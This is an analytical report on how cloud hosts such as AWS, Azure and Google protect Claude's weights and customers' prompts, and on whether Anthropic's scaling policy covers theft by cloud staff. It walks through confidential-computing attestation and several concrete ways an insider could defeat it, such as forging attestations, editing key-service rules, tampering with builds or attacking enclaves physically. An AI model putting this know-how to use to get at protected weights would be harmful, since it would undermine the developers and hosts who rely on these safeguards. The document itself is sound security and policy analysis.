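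The phrase "zero operator access" makes the question of who has access sound more settled than it is, because AWS uses it for its own operators and Anthropic uses it for Anthropic's personnel. Someone who reads only Anthropic's documentation might conclude that nobody can reach the machines that run Claude on Bedrock, but Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention Amazon's staff.

### Which Claude models run on Mantle

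Customers send requests to Bedrock through two web addresses, or endpoints: bedrock-runtime and bedrock-mantle. The names suggest that only requests to bedrock-mantle go to Mantle, and Anthropic's documentation used to give a similar impression. In July 2026, *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* described a "legacy" integration for the older models. It noted that five newer models, including Opus 4.7 and Fable 5, ran on the same infrastructure as the bedrock-mantle endpoint even when customers called them through bedrock-runtime. This implied that the older models ran on different infrastructure.

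AWS gives a different account. *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, as worded in August 2026, states that both endpoints run on Mantle and that all Bedrock models benefit from Mantle's zero operator access design. *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, from late November, also describes both endpoints as running on the same engine, and it uses "bedrock-mantle" only as the name of an endpoint.

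| Claude models on Bedrock, late November 2026 | Endpoint | Serving engine |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and most older models | bedrock-runtime | Mantle, according to AWS; Anthropic implied otherwise in July |
| Haiku 4.5 | Both | Mantle, according to AWS |
| Opus 4.7 to 5.5, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5 and 5.1, Mythos 5 and 5.1 | bedrock-mantle; most also on bedrock-runtime | Mantle |
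| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | bedrock-runtime | Mantle, according to AWS |

The newest models are in the last row because Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists them there and the other endpoint does not offer them. A customer going by the names alone would wrongly conclude that Anthropic's most capable models lacked Mantle's protection.

The disagreement about the older models has two plausible explanations. Anthropic may have used "legacy" only for the older way of calling a model, in which case its note about infrastructure was merely incomplete. Or AWS may have moved the older models to Mantle during the summer, in which case the weights of models such as Opus 4.6 were previously on servers that an operator could get permission to enter. Under either explanation, the weights of any Claude model that Bedrock served before Mantle existed would have been on such servers.

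### Who can read prompts and outputs

At the start of June 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the checks for misuse as fully automated, with no human reviewing or accessing prompts or outputs. AWS also said in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* that Bedrock did not store this data, share it with model makers or use it for training.

Fable 5 ended that arrangement for Anthropic's strongest models. When AWS launched it on Bedrock in June, customers could use it only after agreeing to share their data with Anthropic. For Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days, along with human review. Anthropic said some misuse shows up only as a pattern over many exchanges. AWS warned that the data would leave its security boundary.

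Chris Farris, a researcher at the security firm Securosis, argued that this ended Bedrock's neutrality, since the service now passed customers' data to a model maker. The change also affected organisations like the hospital in the earlier examples. US hospitals need a contract with any company that processes patient data for them, and many already had one with AWS. InfoQ reported that such customers now had to work out whether they needed another with Anthropic, and that AWS had given security teams no advance notice.

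By September, Amazon's staff had replaced Anthropic's as the reviewers. AWS announced that it would retain Fable 5.1 data for up to 30 days, with human review by Amazon personnel and no sharing with Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention*, as of late November, confirms this rule and applies it to Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. Customers must choose the "aws_review" setting before using any of the three. The old data-sharing setting still exists, but AWS says choosing it no longer causes any sharing.

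| Claude models on Bedrock | How long AWS or Anthropic keeps traffic | Whose staff may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at launch in June 2026 | 30 days | Anthropic's |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, under the later rule | Up to 30 days | Amazon's |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, for customers in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Not kept, until 31 December 2026 | Nobody's |
| Opus 4.8 | Not kept | Nobody's |

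AWS's documentation is inconsistent about how much of the traffic its reviewers may read. In early November, *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that AWS keeps all traffic for Fable 5 and 5.1, but that only traffic flagged by its classifiers may go to a human reviewer. AWS's retention guide says that it may review the data "on any request". The looser wording may describe the same practice, but if the hospital used Fable to write its letters, it couldn't tell from these pages whether an Amazon employee might read an unflagged one.

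In November AWS also described zero operator access on Bedrock as "subject to" its abuse checks. These checks are lighter for OpenAI's models. For most of those models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days, and checks it automatically.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which AWS and Anthropic built together, is the alternative for customers who can't accept human review. Eligible customers get zero retention for their internal use of Fable 5 and 5.1 until the end of 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, for automated checks. AWS says customers will be able to hold the data in their own AWS accounts, under their own encryption keys, with no human review. In early November, these storage features were still only planned.

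Moving the review from Anthropic to Amazon was probably better for most customers, who had already agreed to trust AWS. It creates a risk for Anthropic, because Amazon, a competitor as well as an investor, now stores Fable's answers for up to 30 days and could in principle use them for distillation. AWS says it never uses customers' Bedrock data to train models, so using the answers this way would break a public promise.

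The new rule also shows that Anthropic can influence what Amazon's employees do inside a service that Anthropic's own staff can't enter. AWS says that some model makers require it to carry out human review as a condition of access to their models. Anthropic could presumably also have asked for conditions on how its weights are handled, such as limits on who may copy them or a right to see the logs. AWS's customer documentation has no reason to mention such terms, so their absence is weak evidence about whether they exist.

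### Claude in customers' own data centres

In December 2026 AWS and Anthropic announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) describes the offer, which is part of a service called AWS AI Factories. The customer provides the building, power and network connection, and AWS installs, operates and maintains the machines. The system works much like a private AWS region. Akbank, a Turkish bank, is an early customer and uses Claude for customer support and risk management.

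Akbank's programmers send prompts to Claude and get answers back through Bedrock's APIs, as they would from any other region. They don't receive the weights as a file. But all the computation happens inside Akbank's perimeter, so machines there must hold a readable copy of the weights in memory.

Wheatley reports that Nitro v7 ensures "zero operator access" to the underlying data, and that neither AWS nor Anthropic can reach a customer's workload. Here the phrase is about protecting the bank's data from both companies' staff. It doesn't address whether the bank's own staff could get at Claude.

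AWS decides who may enter its own data centres, but the customer owns the building that houses an AI Factory, so the customer's guards, electricians and managers may be able to get near the machines. Nitro's design doesn't rule out an attack on the memory of a running server, which takes skill, equipment and uninterrupted time. A technician in an AWS building would have trouble getting that time, but a customer who owns the building might not.

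The risk also depends on the customer. A bank has little reason to steal a model and much to lose if caught. But AWS originally aimed AI Factories at governments as well as regulated industries, and some governments have the expertise to attack hardware and the legal power to seize it. AWS could reduce the risk by locking its racks in a cage with its own cameras, keeping its own guards on site, or using only processors and AI chips that encrypt their memory. Wheatley's report doesn't cover these arrangements. According to the report, Claude Fable will be available in only a limited number of regions, which might reflect caution about where its weights go or just a shortage of suitable machines.

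## Confidential computing as a way to keep the host out

Whether Claude runs in a building the customer owns, as in an AI Factory, or on machines Amazon owns, as on Bedrock, Anthropic depends on other people's rules about who may get near the weights. Confidential computing offers a technical alternative, in which hardware stops the machine's owner from reading the data a program is working on. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that it allows one company to run a chip, another to secure it and a third to control the data. For example, Microsoft could run the servers that hold a developer's weights while a chipmaker such as Intel guaranteed that nobody at Microsoft could read them.

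### How a protected machine gets the key

The program runs in a protected space called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which can be a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks everything else on the server, including the hypervisor, from reading it. It also disables the debugging tools that engineers could otherwise use to watch the program run.

The developer still has to get the weights into the enclave without giving the host the key to them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular), sets out a design for doing this. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes much the same procedure.

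1. The developer builds the serving program and calculates its measurement, a cryptographic fingerprint of the kind that Mantle's machines record.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, along with a rule that lists the approved measurement. The host can then store the encrypted file anywhere, since it is unreadable without the key.
3. The host starts the program in an enclave, and the hardware measures the software as it loads.
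4. The key service sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before. The enclave returns an attestation, which contains the measurement, the random number and a temporary public key. The hardware signs it with a private key of its own.
5. The key service checks the attestation. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, lists the three things to check: that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, that the measurement is an approved one, and that the random number is fresh.
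6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only this enclave can open it.
7. The enclave decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

The developer now has to protect a key of about 32 bytes, where before it had to protect every copy of a 400-gigabyte file.

Suppose the approved program has the measurement 4d17 (real ones are much longer), and an engineer at the host adds a few lines that write the decrypted weights to a disk. His altered program has the measurement 9ba2. He can start it in an enclave, and the hardware signs an attestation for 9ba2. But only 4d17 is on the key service's list, so the service doesn't release the key. The engineer can't decrypt the weights, and the key service has a record of his request.

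If he resends an old attestation from the genuine program, its random number will be out of date. If he changes 9ba2 to 4d17 in his own attestation, the signature will no longer match the document. He could start the genuine program, which would get the key, but it has no command for writing out the weights and he can't read its memory. To get the weights, he would have to attack the hardware, get 9ba2 onto the approved list, or slip his extra lines into the program before the developer approves it.

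The AI chip complicates this because it is separate from the main processor, and the weights have to travel between the two. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used GPU, has a confidential mode in which it receives the weights encrypted, decrypts them in its own private memory and can produce its own attestation. For a chip without such a mode, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest attaching the chip to the enclave so that no other program can use it. They warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted.

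### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* states that any component able to read the weights, prompts or answers must be inside the attested boundary. Serving software is large and changes often, so a developer that put all of it inside would have to approve a new measurement at every update and would give a thief more code to search for bugs.

*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a design that puts as little software as possible inside the trusted virtual machine. A small program called a loader runs there, where it decrypts the weights, passes them to the AI chip and returns encrypted results. Most of the serving software stays outside, where engineers can change it freely without being able to expose the weights. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and that system is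 supposed to guarantee that several engineers have reviewed the code.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the server, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The host, the developer and the customer also each treat the other two as possible attackers. A design that met this standard would protect the weights equally from a dishonest technician and a dishonest host company, because it wouldn't rely on anyone at the host behaving well.

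They also list many ways in which a real system could fall short of the standard. Several matter especially for a host's employees.

- Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can approve a program of his own. On AWS, a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, identify their key and give himself permission to use it with one small edit.
- An approved program may turn out to have a security flaw. If the developer forgets to remove the old measurement from the list, an attacker can start the flawed version, get the key and exploit the flaw.
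- An enclave started in debug mode can be watched from outside, so the key service has to reject it.
- Somebody who controls the computers on which engineers build the enclave's program can add malicious code before anyone measures it. The result would have an approved measurement.
- A thief who copies the encrypted weights can keep them for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

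The build problem is especially difficult for Bedrock. If Amazon builds the enclave's program, Anthropic can't be sure that the program doesn't copy the weights. If Anthropic builds it, Amazon can't be sure that the program doesn't send customers' prompts to Anthropic, which Amazon has promised most of its customers won't happen. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting both companies read the source code and making the build reproducible, so that anyone who builds the program from that code gets exactly the same file. Each company could then build it separately and compare measurements. Making the build reproducible takes work because every build tool has to behave identically each time.

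The design protects the weights only while the model is answering prompts. An unencrypted backup elsewhere would defeat it, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. So would an unencrypted copy that the host received before the developer adopted the system. The host could also run the model without seeing the weights. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, concludes that the technology is a useful but partial defence against privileged operators.

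Anthropic also acknowledged in June 2025 that its own version fell short of the design. It wrote that it was "still early in this work" and that the features needed to share encrypted memory between a server and an AI chip were not yet well established. Until they were, it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor, which separates Anthropic's loader from the rest of the server. In that version, Anthropic therefore has to trust the host's hypervisor engineers and the technicians in the building, whom confidential computing is supposed to exclude.

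### Who controls the root of trust

A key service accepts an attestation because it trusts the key that signed it. That key and the hardware that guards it are the root of trust. If the wrong person controls the root, they can sign an attestation for a machine that has no protection, and the key service will accept it and the later steps will proceed as usual.

On AWS, the host supplies the root of trust. AWS designs the Nitro hardware, writes and signs its firmware, and provides NitroTPM, the module that signs attestations, including those Mantle relies on. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list theft of the hypervisor's private signing key as one way an attacker could forge attestations, but AWS as a company would not need to steal it.

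Intel, AMD and NVIDIA don't rent out Azure's servers, so their signatures are stronger evidence than the host's own. Microsoft explains that NVIDIA gives each GPU with this feature a unique identity during manufacturing, which customers can use to check the chip's state themselves. Microsoft introduced new Azure machines with Intel's protection in February 2026 (Parkhe, 2026, *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel® TDX confidential VMs*), and Azure also offers machines with AMD's. To forge an attestation from one of these machines, a Microsoft engineer would need to extract a key from the chip or get help from its manufacturer.

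The same engineer wouldn't have to forge anything if Microsoft also ran the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a key service belonging to the host "breaks" the assurance, because the host could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights. They say the same of any key service that is outside the developer's control and protected only by software rules.

| Whose hardware signs the attestation | If the host runs the key service | If the developer runs the key service |
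|---|---|---|
| The host's (NitroTPM) | The host could use the key without forging anything | The host could forge an attestation with its own signing key |
| A chipmaker's (Intel, AMD or NVIDIA) | The host could bypass the key service's rules | The host would need a flaw in the hardware, a physical attack or the chipmaker's help |

Even when the host controls both, attestation protects the weights from some of its employees. A Bedrock engineer who altered the serving program would need an accomplice on the team that approves measurements or the team that signs Nitro's firmware. This is a much bigger obstacle for one dishonest person than for an executive to whom all three teams report, because attestation only moves trust from one part of Amazon to another.

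Running its own key service would also let a developer stop new machines from loading its model, which it can't do on Bedrock today. When Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had to ask AWS to cut off customers' access. With its own key service, it could have refused the key to every machine that started after that. Machines already running would have kept the weights in memory until somebody restarted them, unless Anthropic had built in an expiry time. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

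Hosts and developers both have reasons to avoid this arrangement. If Anthropic's key service failed, Amazon could not start new copies of Claude when demand rose, and Amazon's customers would probably blame Amazon. The developer would have to defend the service against attacks over the internet and write error-free code to check attestations. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe placing the key service inside an enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else. They say the two highest of the five security levels in a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights effectively require this. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so they would have to run without interruption to keep the key.

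Auditors could also check the host using a public record of the code that Microsoft signs for its confidential services, which Azure's chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, described in *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (2026). They could use the record to find out what was running at a particular time. This would help expose a malicious update afterwards, though by then the weights might have been stolen. Cohere, a smaller AI developer, uses a service run by Intel rather than the host to verify the attestations for its encrypted product, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

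### Physical attacks in 2025

Memory encryption is partly intended to stop an attacker with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that it can fail against such an attacker. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they extracted secret keys from the latest Intel and AMD enclaves, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. Two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, had come out only weeks before, but according to SecurityWeek they worked only on servers with an older type of memory.

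Losing an attestation key is worse than losing the contents of one server, because whoever has the key can make an unprotected machine look protected. The researchers also showed that breaking an enclave on the server's main processor undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, because their confidential mode relies on that enclave.

Intel and AMD published advisories but did not plan to fix the problem. SC Media reports that both considered the attack out of scope, meaning that their enclaves were never designed to withstand it. That position is defensible for most customers, who worry about remote hackers, but much less reassuring for a developer worried about its host, whose staff have physical access to the data centre. RAND's recommendations for its top two levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, include enclaves protected against physical attacks.

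Locked racks, cameras and a rule that people work in pairs would make such an attack harder for a lone technician. But the host provides all of these, so the developer is again relying on the host's controls. The published attacks involved Intel, AMD and NVIDIA products and are not evidence either way about whether Nitro would withstand a similar attack.

### Azure's confidential inferencing and its cost

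Microsoft has offered a confidential version of one of its AI services since September 2024. *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing* describes how it works. The customer's software encrypts a request before sending it, and the Azure systems that handle billing, login checks and traffic receive only encrypted text. A key service releases the private keys to virtual machines with confidential GPUs after verifying that the machines comply with a published policy. Before sending anything, the customer's software can check evidence that a trustworthy key service manages the keys.

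If the hospital used this service to transcribe a doctor's dictation, an Azure engineer who intercepted the request could not read it. But the system's keys decrypt requests, not files of model weights, and Microsoft runs the key service itself.

The service also has no secret weights to protect. Microsoft's *Azure AI Confidential Inferencing Preview* announced it for Whisper, a speech recognition model whose weights OpenAI had published in 2022. Russinovich's 2026 slides list Whisper as the only OpenAI model with confidential inferencing, apparently still in preview. Bicakci describes the service as running a large language model, but Microsoft's material doesn't support that.

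Confidential computing seems to slow models only slightly, at least on a small scale. *General Availability* (Hande, 2024), the Microsoft post announcing Azure machines with confidential H100 GPUs, recommended them for small and medium-sized models. In the tests it described, each on a single GPU, the slowdown was negligible for most models and larger for small ones. Encrypting the traffic between the processor and the GPU takes time, and that time is a larger share of the total for a small model, which does less calculation. Processing more requests at once reduced the slowdown.

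Huawei researchers found the same pattern on one of the company's own AI chips. In *ASCEND-CC*, Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024) modified the chip's firmware so that the model's owner would not have to trust the rest of the server. Their system slowed a model with 125 million weights by 0.91 percent and one with 8 billion weights by 0.028 percent.

Both sets of figures date from 2024 and come from companies that sell the hardware or rent it out. They are also of little use for judging frontier models, which are too large for one chip. When a model is spread over many chips, the chips exchange data constantly, and a confidential system has to protect the connections between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave those connections out of their design. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda that draws on interviews with experts in industry and government,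 still asks researchers to measure the overhead across different hardware, models and workloads.

### Whether frontier weights are protected this way

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said that it uses confidential computing to protect the weights of any production model on a partner's cloud. Either could be doing so without announcing it, although it would have commercial reasons to advertise the protection.

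AWS comes closest to making a claim about weights, saying that the parts of Mantle that handle them use attestation. AWS makes the root of trust for that attestation and hasn't said whether Anthropic or OpenAI holds any of the keys. Google's preview of OpenAI's models does not yet use confidential computing.

Gekker and colleagues write that Microsoft and OpenAI are working together to bring confidential computing to production on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. They call the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial" and list practical obstacles, such as managing keys on a large scale and investigating a failure inside an enclave that nobody can inspect. Some of them work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies and could profit if their advice is followed. They disclose this conflict, and RAND had independent reviewers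 examine the paper with it in mind. A company that wanted to sell more security work would also have little reason to exaggerate how much is already finished.

An outside forecast also suggests that the work isn't complete. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70 percent. These services would hide users' requests even from the developer, and the same enclaves could protect the weights.

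Cohere already sells a product that, according to its *Security Model*, is designed to protect prompts and responses even from the operator of the underlying infrastructure. This promise covers customers' data, so it isn't a precedent for protecting a frontier developer's weights, although the same kind of enclave could protect both.

Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip is a further obstacle. Jang notes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips, Google's AI chips (called TPUs) and NVIDIA's GPUs, and that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing when she wrote. Gekker and colleagues count Trainium among the hardware that engineers can work with now. Jang argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. If Anthropic protected a model on NVIDIA GPUs in Azure but ran the same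 model unprotected on TPUs at Google, a thief could target Google instead, and Anthropic would have to trust Google's staff.

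## Whether cloud staff are insiders under Anthropic's security standard

Until confidential computing protects Claude on every kind of chip that runs it, Anthropic has to trust staff at Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In May 2025 it published a list of attackers it promised to protect its weights from. Whether the list includes a cloud host's staff depends mostly on the word "insider", and Anthropic did not say whose employees it meant. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise, and two Anthropic employees replied to him.

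### The attackers Anthropic listed

The list is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (RSP), which took effect on 14 May 2025. The RSP requires stronger protection for more dangerous models. A model needs the ASL-3 Security Standard if, for example, it could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. For such models, Anthropic commits to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

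The standard covers attacks by hacktivists, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic excludes state programmes that target it specifically. It also excludes about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from previously unknown software flaws.

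A footnote narrows the entry for internal employees. Anthropic promises robust controls against "basic" insiders, but not against "sophisticated" insiders or those a state has compromised. It defines the first two categories by access. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, to systems that process model weights, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request temporary access. An engineer who can log in to the inference servers is therefore a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill.

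Earlier versions excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates. It explained in the policy's changelog that the weapons danger behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that it thought a universal jailbreak (a way of prompting that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the relatively small number of employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk. This argument underrates one kind of theft, because a single employee who copied the weights could post them online for anyone to use, and Anthropic could not recall them, whereas it can patch a jailbreak.

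The policy also requires Anthropic to document how every relevant model will meet the standard, even in a third party's environment that may have different safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, checks that major contracts, including deployment partnerships, are consistent with it. Somebody at Anthropic should therefore have compared the hosting contracts with the list of attackers.

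Later that month Anthropic applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, and explained how it met the clause on partners. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), partners must implement security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own. These include role-based access, multi-party code review, audit logs, access approval, and protections against insider threats. At Anthropic, an employee who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. If "equivalent" means equally strict, an AWS engineer would have to follow much the same steps. Anthropic described outside audits of its own security programme, but not how it checks its partners' security.

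Its list of ways an attacker might get in mostly presents hosts as victims. The list includes attacks on cloud infrastructure providers, and its physical attacks are office break-ins and coercion of employees. The entry closest to a dishonest host is an attacker "with legitimate but limited access" who expands that access, which could describe a data-centre technician as well as an Anthropic employee.

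### Habryka's argument

Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025) on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months earlier.

1. Anthropic promises protection against corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Customers can use Claude in many cloud regions, so the weights are probably in many of these companies' ordinary data centres. Anthropic is unlikely to have its own cameras there, or access logs that the host could not alter.
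3. A senior executive who wanted the weights could therefore get a team to the machines. Someone might edit the access logs, or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine.
4. A competent team with unlimited physical access could read the weights from a running machine. Habryka cited the design for confidential inference by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and noted that most of its recommendations were not standard practice in data centres.
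5. Anthropic is therefore not well protected against a group on its own list.

He considered two ways Anthropic might avoid this conclusion. It could call the hosts' staff sophisticated insiders, but everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. It could also count the hosts among the ten or so excluded groups. He thought this was unlikely to work, because the theft wouldn't need previously unknown software flaws, and a list that included Amazon and Google would probably need more than ten organisations.

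His fourth step is stronger than one commenter allowed. The commenter replied that AWS's Nitro design gives no employee a way to reach customer data, and that being near a server is different from having access to it. That is a good answer to the idea that an executive could walk up and log in. But the outside review the commenter cited assessed Nitro's design and APIs, not whether someone with tools could tamper with an opened server. Only a month before, researchers had extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors by physical attack.

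The third step is weaker. An executive can't edit logs or open a server alone, and anyone he recruits could refuse or report him. Anthropic promised protection against "most attackers", so it could argue that failing to stop three unusual companies wouldn't break the promise. That defence is awkward, because these companies have more use for Claude's weights than almost any other company that might steal them.

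Habryka guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. Max Hodak, a technology entrepreneur, told him there was almost no chance that Microsoft had a team spying on American companies that were its own customers. Hodak added that such a theft would almost certainly be a felony and would permanently damage Microsoft. Habryka replied that Volkswagen had committed fraud over its cars' emissions with less to gain.

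He also described a case in which theft might pay. Suppose 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depended on having the best model, and stealing Claude raised its chance of having one by 10 percentage points. The expected gain would be 3 percent of the company's value. With a 10 percent risk of getting caught, the theft would pay unless exposure cost Microsoft more than 30 percent of its value. The calculation leaves out the risk to executives, who could go to prison for a gain that went mostly to shareholders. A year with no reported theft wouldn't refute a 6 percent estimate, and a successful theft might never become public.

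Habryka said he didn't know whether good security at Anthropic was good for the world, since weak security might slow the race between developers. He wanted to know whether the RSP actually influenced what Anthropic did.

### What Anthropic's employees answered

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied first. He wrote that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions for the hosts. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation. He added that Anthropic would "eventually" do so for ASL-4 and above, which could mean extending that higher standard to the clouds or making exceptions to it. He said he couldn't discuss specific partners.

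Habryka then asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of the hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern, and added some off-the-record remarks. The reply is compatible with Clinton's public comment, since Anthropic can apply one standard everywhere and still leave certain people out of the threats it covers. But someone who had read only the public comment would probably have thought the standard covered theft by the host.

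Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the RSP at Anthropic, wrote the second reply and defended it in several comments. He said the threat Habryka described was out of scope, as the changelog made clear, and that this was separate from Clinton's point about security at the cloud providers. He doubted that the hosts had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that executives would support such a theft until AI was far more capable.

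Karnofsky also defended the broad meaning of "insider". He thought it natural to group people with authorised access because they are all hard to defend against for similar reasons. He considered defending against them less urgent, because companies already have their own reasons to vet them and limit their number. At this level of AI capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that kept out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them.

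Habryka objected that the broad meaning excluded, by his estimate, 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and others he had asked had understood the policy to exclude 50 to 100. He didn't explain how he reached either figure, and neither company has published a count to check them against.

Karnofsky answered that the excluded people outside Anthropic were probably fewer than those inside it, and that he didn't think thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights. If about 50 to 100 of Anthropic's own staff are excluded, the total would probably be under 200. The two men's estimates differed partly because Habryka was counting everyone who could get at a machine that processes weights, while Karnofsky was counting people with permission to access the weights.

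Anthropic's footnote supports Habryka's way of counting, because it refers to access to "systems that process model weights" rather than permission to access the weights themselves. Karnofsky conceded that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. He asked around but still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote that way.

After this concession, the promise again covered many of the hosts' staff. Karnofsky said he considered the attackers in scope to include partner employees who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against them. But he also said that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls, that the decision was not his, and that he was not personally confident that such people would find the weights hard to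 steal. He said Anthropic would still treat a theft by someone outside the standard's scope as a security incident.

### Which people each reading covers

The table applies three possible meanings of "insider" to four people. "Covered" means that Anthropic promised to be highly protected against theft by that person.

| Person | Insiders are Anthropic's own staff | Insiders include partner staff with authorised access to weights | Insiders include anyone with access to machines that process weights |
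|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic researcher who can request the weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Bedrock engineer with permission to handle the weights | Covered only as a member of a listed group | Excluded | Excluded |
| Data-centre technician without that permission | Covered only as a member of a listed group | Covered | Excluded |
| Host executive without that permission who sends a team | Covered as corporate espionage | Covered | Probably excluded |

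Neither side discussed a gap in the first meaning. If insiders are only Anthropic's staff, a Bedrock engineer who acts alone to steal the weights and sell them is not an internal employee, an espionage team or a hacker group. Anthropic may have regarded her as an ordinary criminal, but lone criminals are not on the list.

The second meaning, Karnofsky's, has a different problem. Whether the same theft was in scope would depend on whom the executive in the last row asked to carry it out, because he could choose the Bedrock engineer, whom the promise excludes.

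The policy's wording favours the first meaning. Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" and justified the exclusion by the small number of "employees" who could steal a model. It did apply the word "insider" to people at its partners when it listed "insider threat protections" among the controls partners must have. But requiring partners to guard against those people is hard to reconcile with leaving them out of the standard.

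Habryka said he was 75 percent confident that a neutral third party would prefer his reading. He had consulted between 5 and 15 people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and had asked AI models, whose answers also supported his reading. This is modest evidence, since he chose the people and wrote the questions.

Habryka therefore made a good case that the policy was ambiguous, but he did not show that Anthropic violated it. Under either his reading or Karnofsky's, Anthropic broke its promise only if a host's staff could take the weights without much difficulty. Anthropic would have trouble finding out whether they could, because it has no access to the Bedrock accounts that hold the weights, and outsiders have even less evidence.

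He suggested, in order of preference, that Anthropic openly exempt the major hosts, use a word other than "insider" for the people it meant to exclude, or at least define "insider". Karnofsky said he would press for the next version to clarify the point or change it. Until then the ambiguity favoured Anthropic, because another footnote lets its chief executive or Responsible Scaling Officer decide what an unintentionally ambiguous passage means.

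### How CISA and RAND use the word

Karnofsky supported his reading with a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair workers. By that definition, an Amazon engineer on Bedrock who has permission to handle Claude's weights is an insider at Anthropic.

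CISA's definition is less helpful for classifying the technician. Amazon has authorised him to enter its building and repair its servers, which makes him an insider at Amazon, but Anthropic has not authorised him to do anything with the weights. The definition is written for a single organisation that owns the resources and decides who may use them, whereas on Bedrock Amazon owns the servers and Anthropic owns the model.

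CISA defines insiders broadly so that organisations will watch more people, whereas Anthropic used "sophisticated insider" to describe people its standard would not cover. A broad definition of Anthropic's term therefore means the standard covers fewer people.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is closer to the subject, and Anthropic listed it among the guidance it would follow where appropriate. One commenter searched the report for "insider" and found that almost every mention referred to employees. In one passage, RAND describes reducing insider threats, "e.g., company employees", as a key goal of the third of its five security levels. As the commenter noted, the "e.g." allows for other kinds of insiders, but RAND usually uses the word to mean employees.

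The passage also makes the May 2025 change seem like more than a minor revision. RAND expects a company to start, at the third level, reducing the risk from its own employees. Anthropic left out every employee who can request access to systems that process weights, who are the employees best placed to steal the weights.

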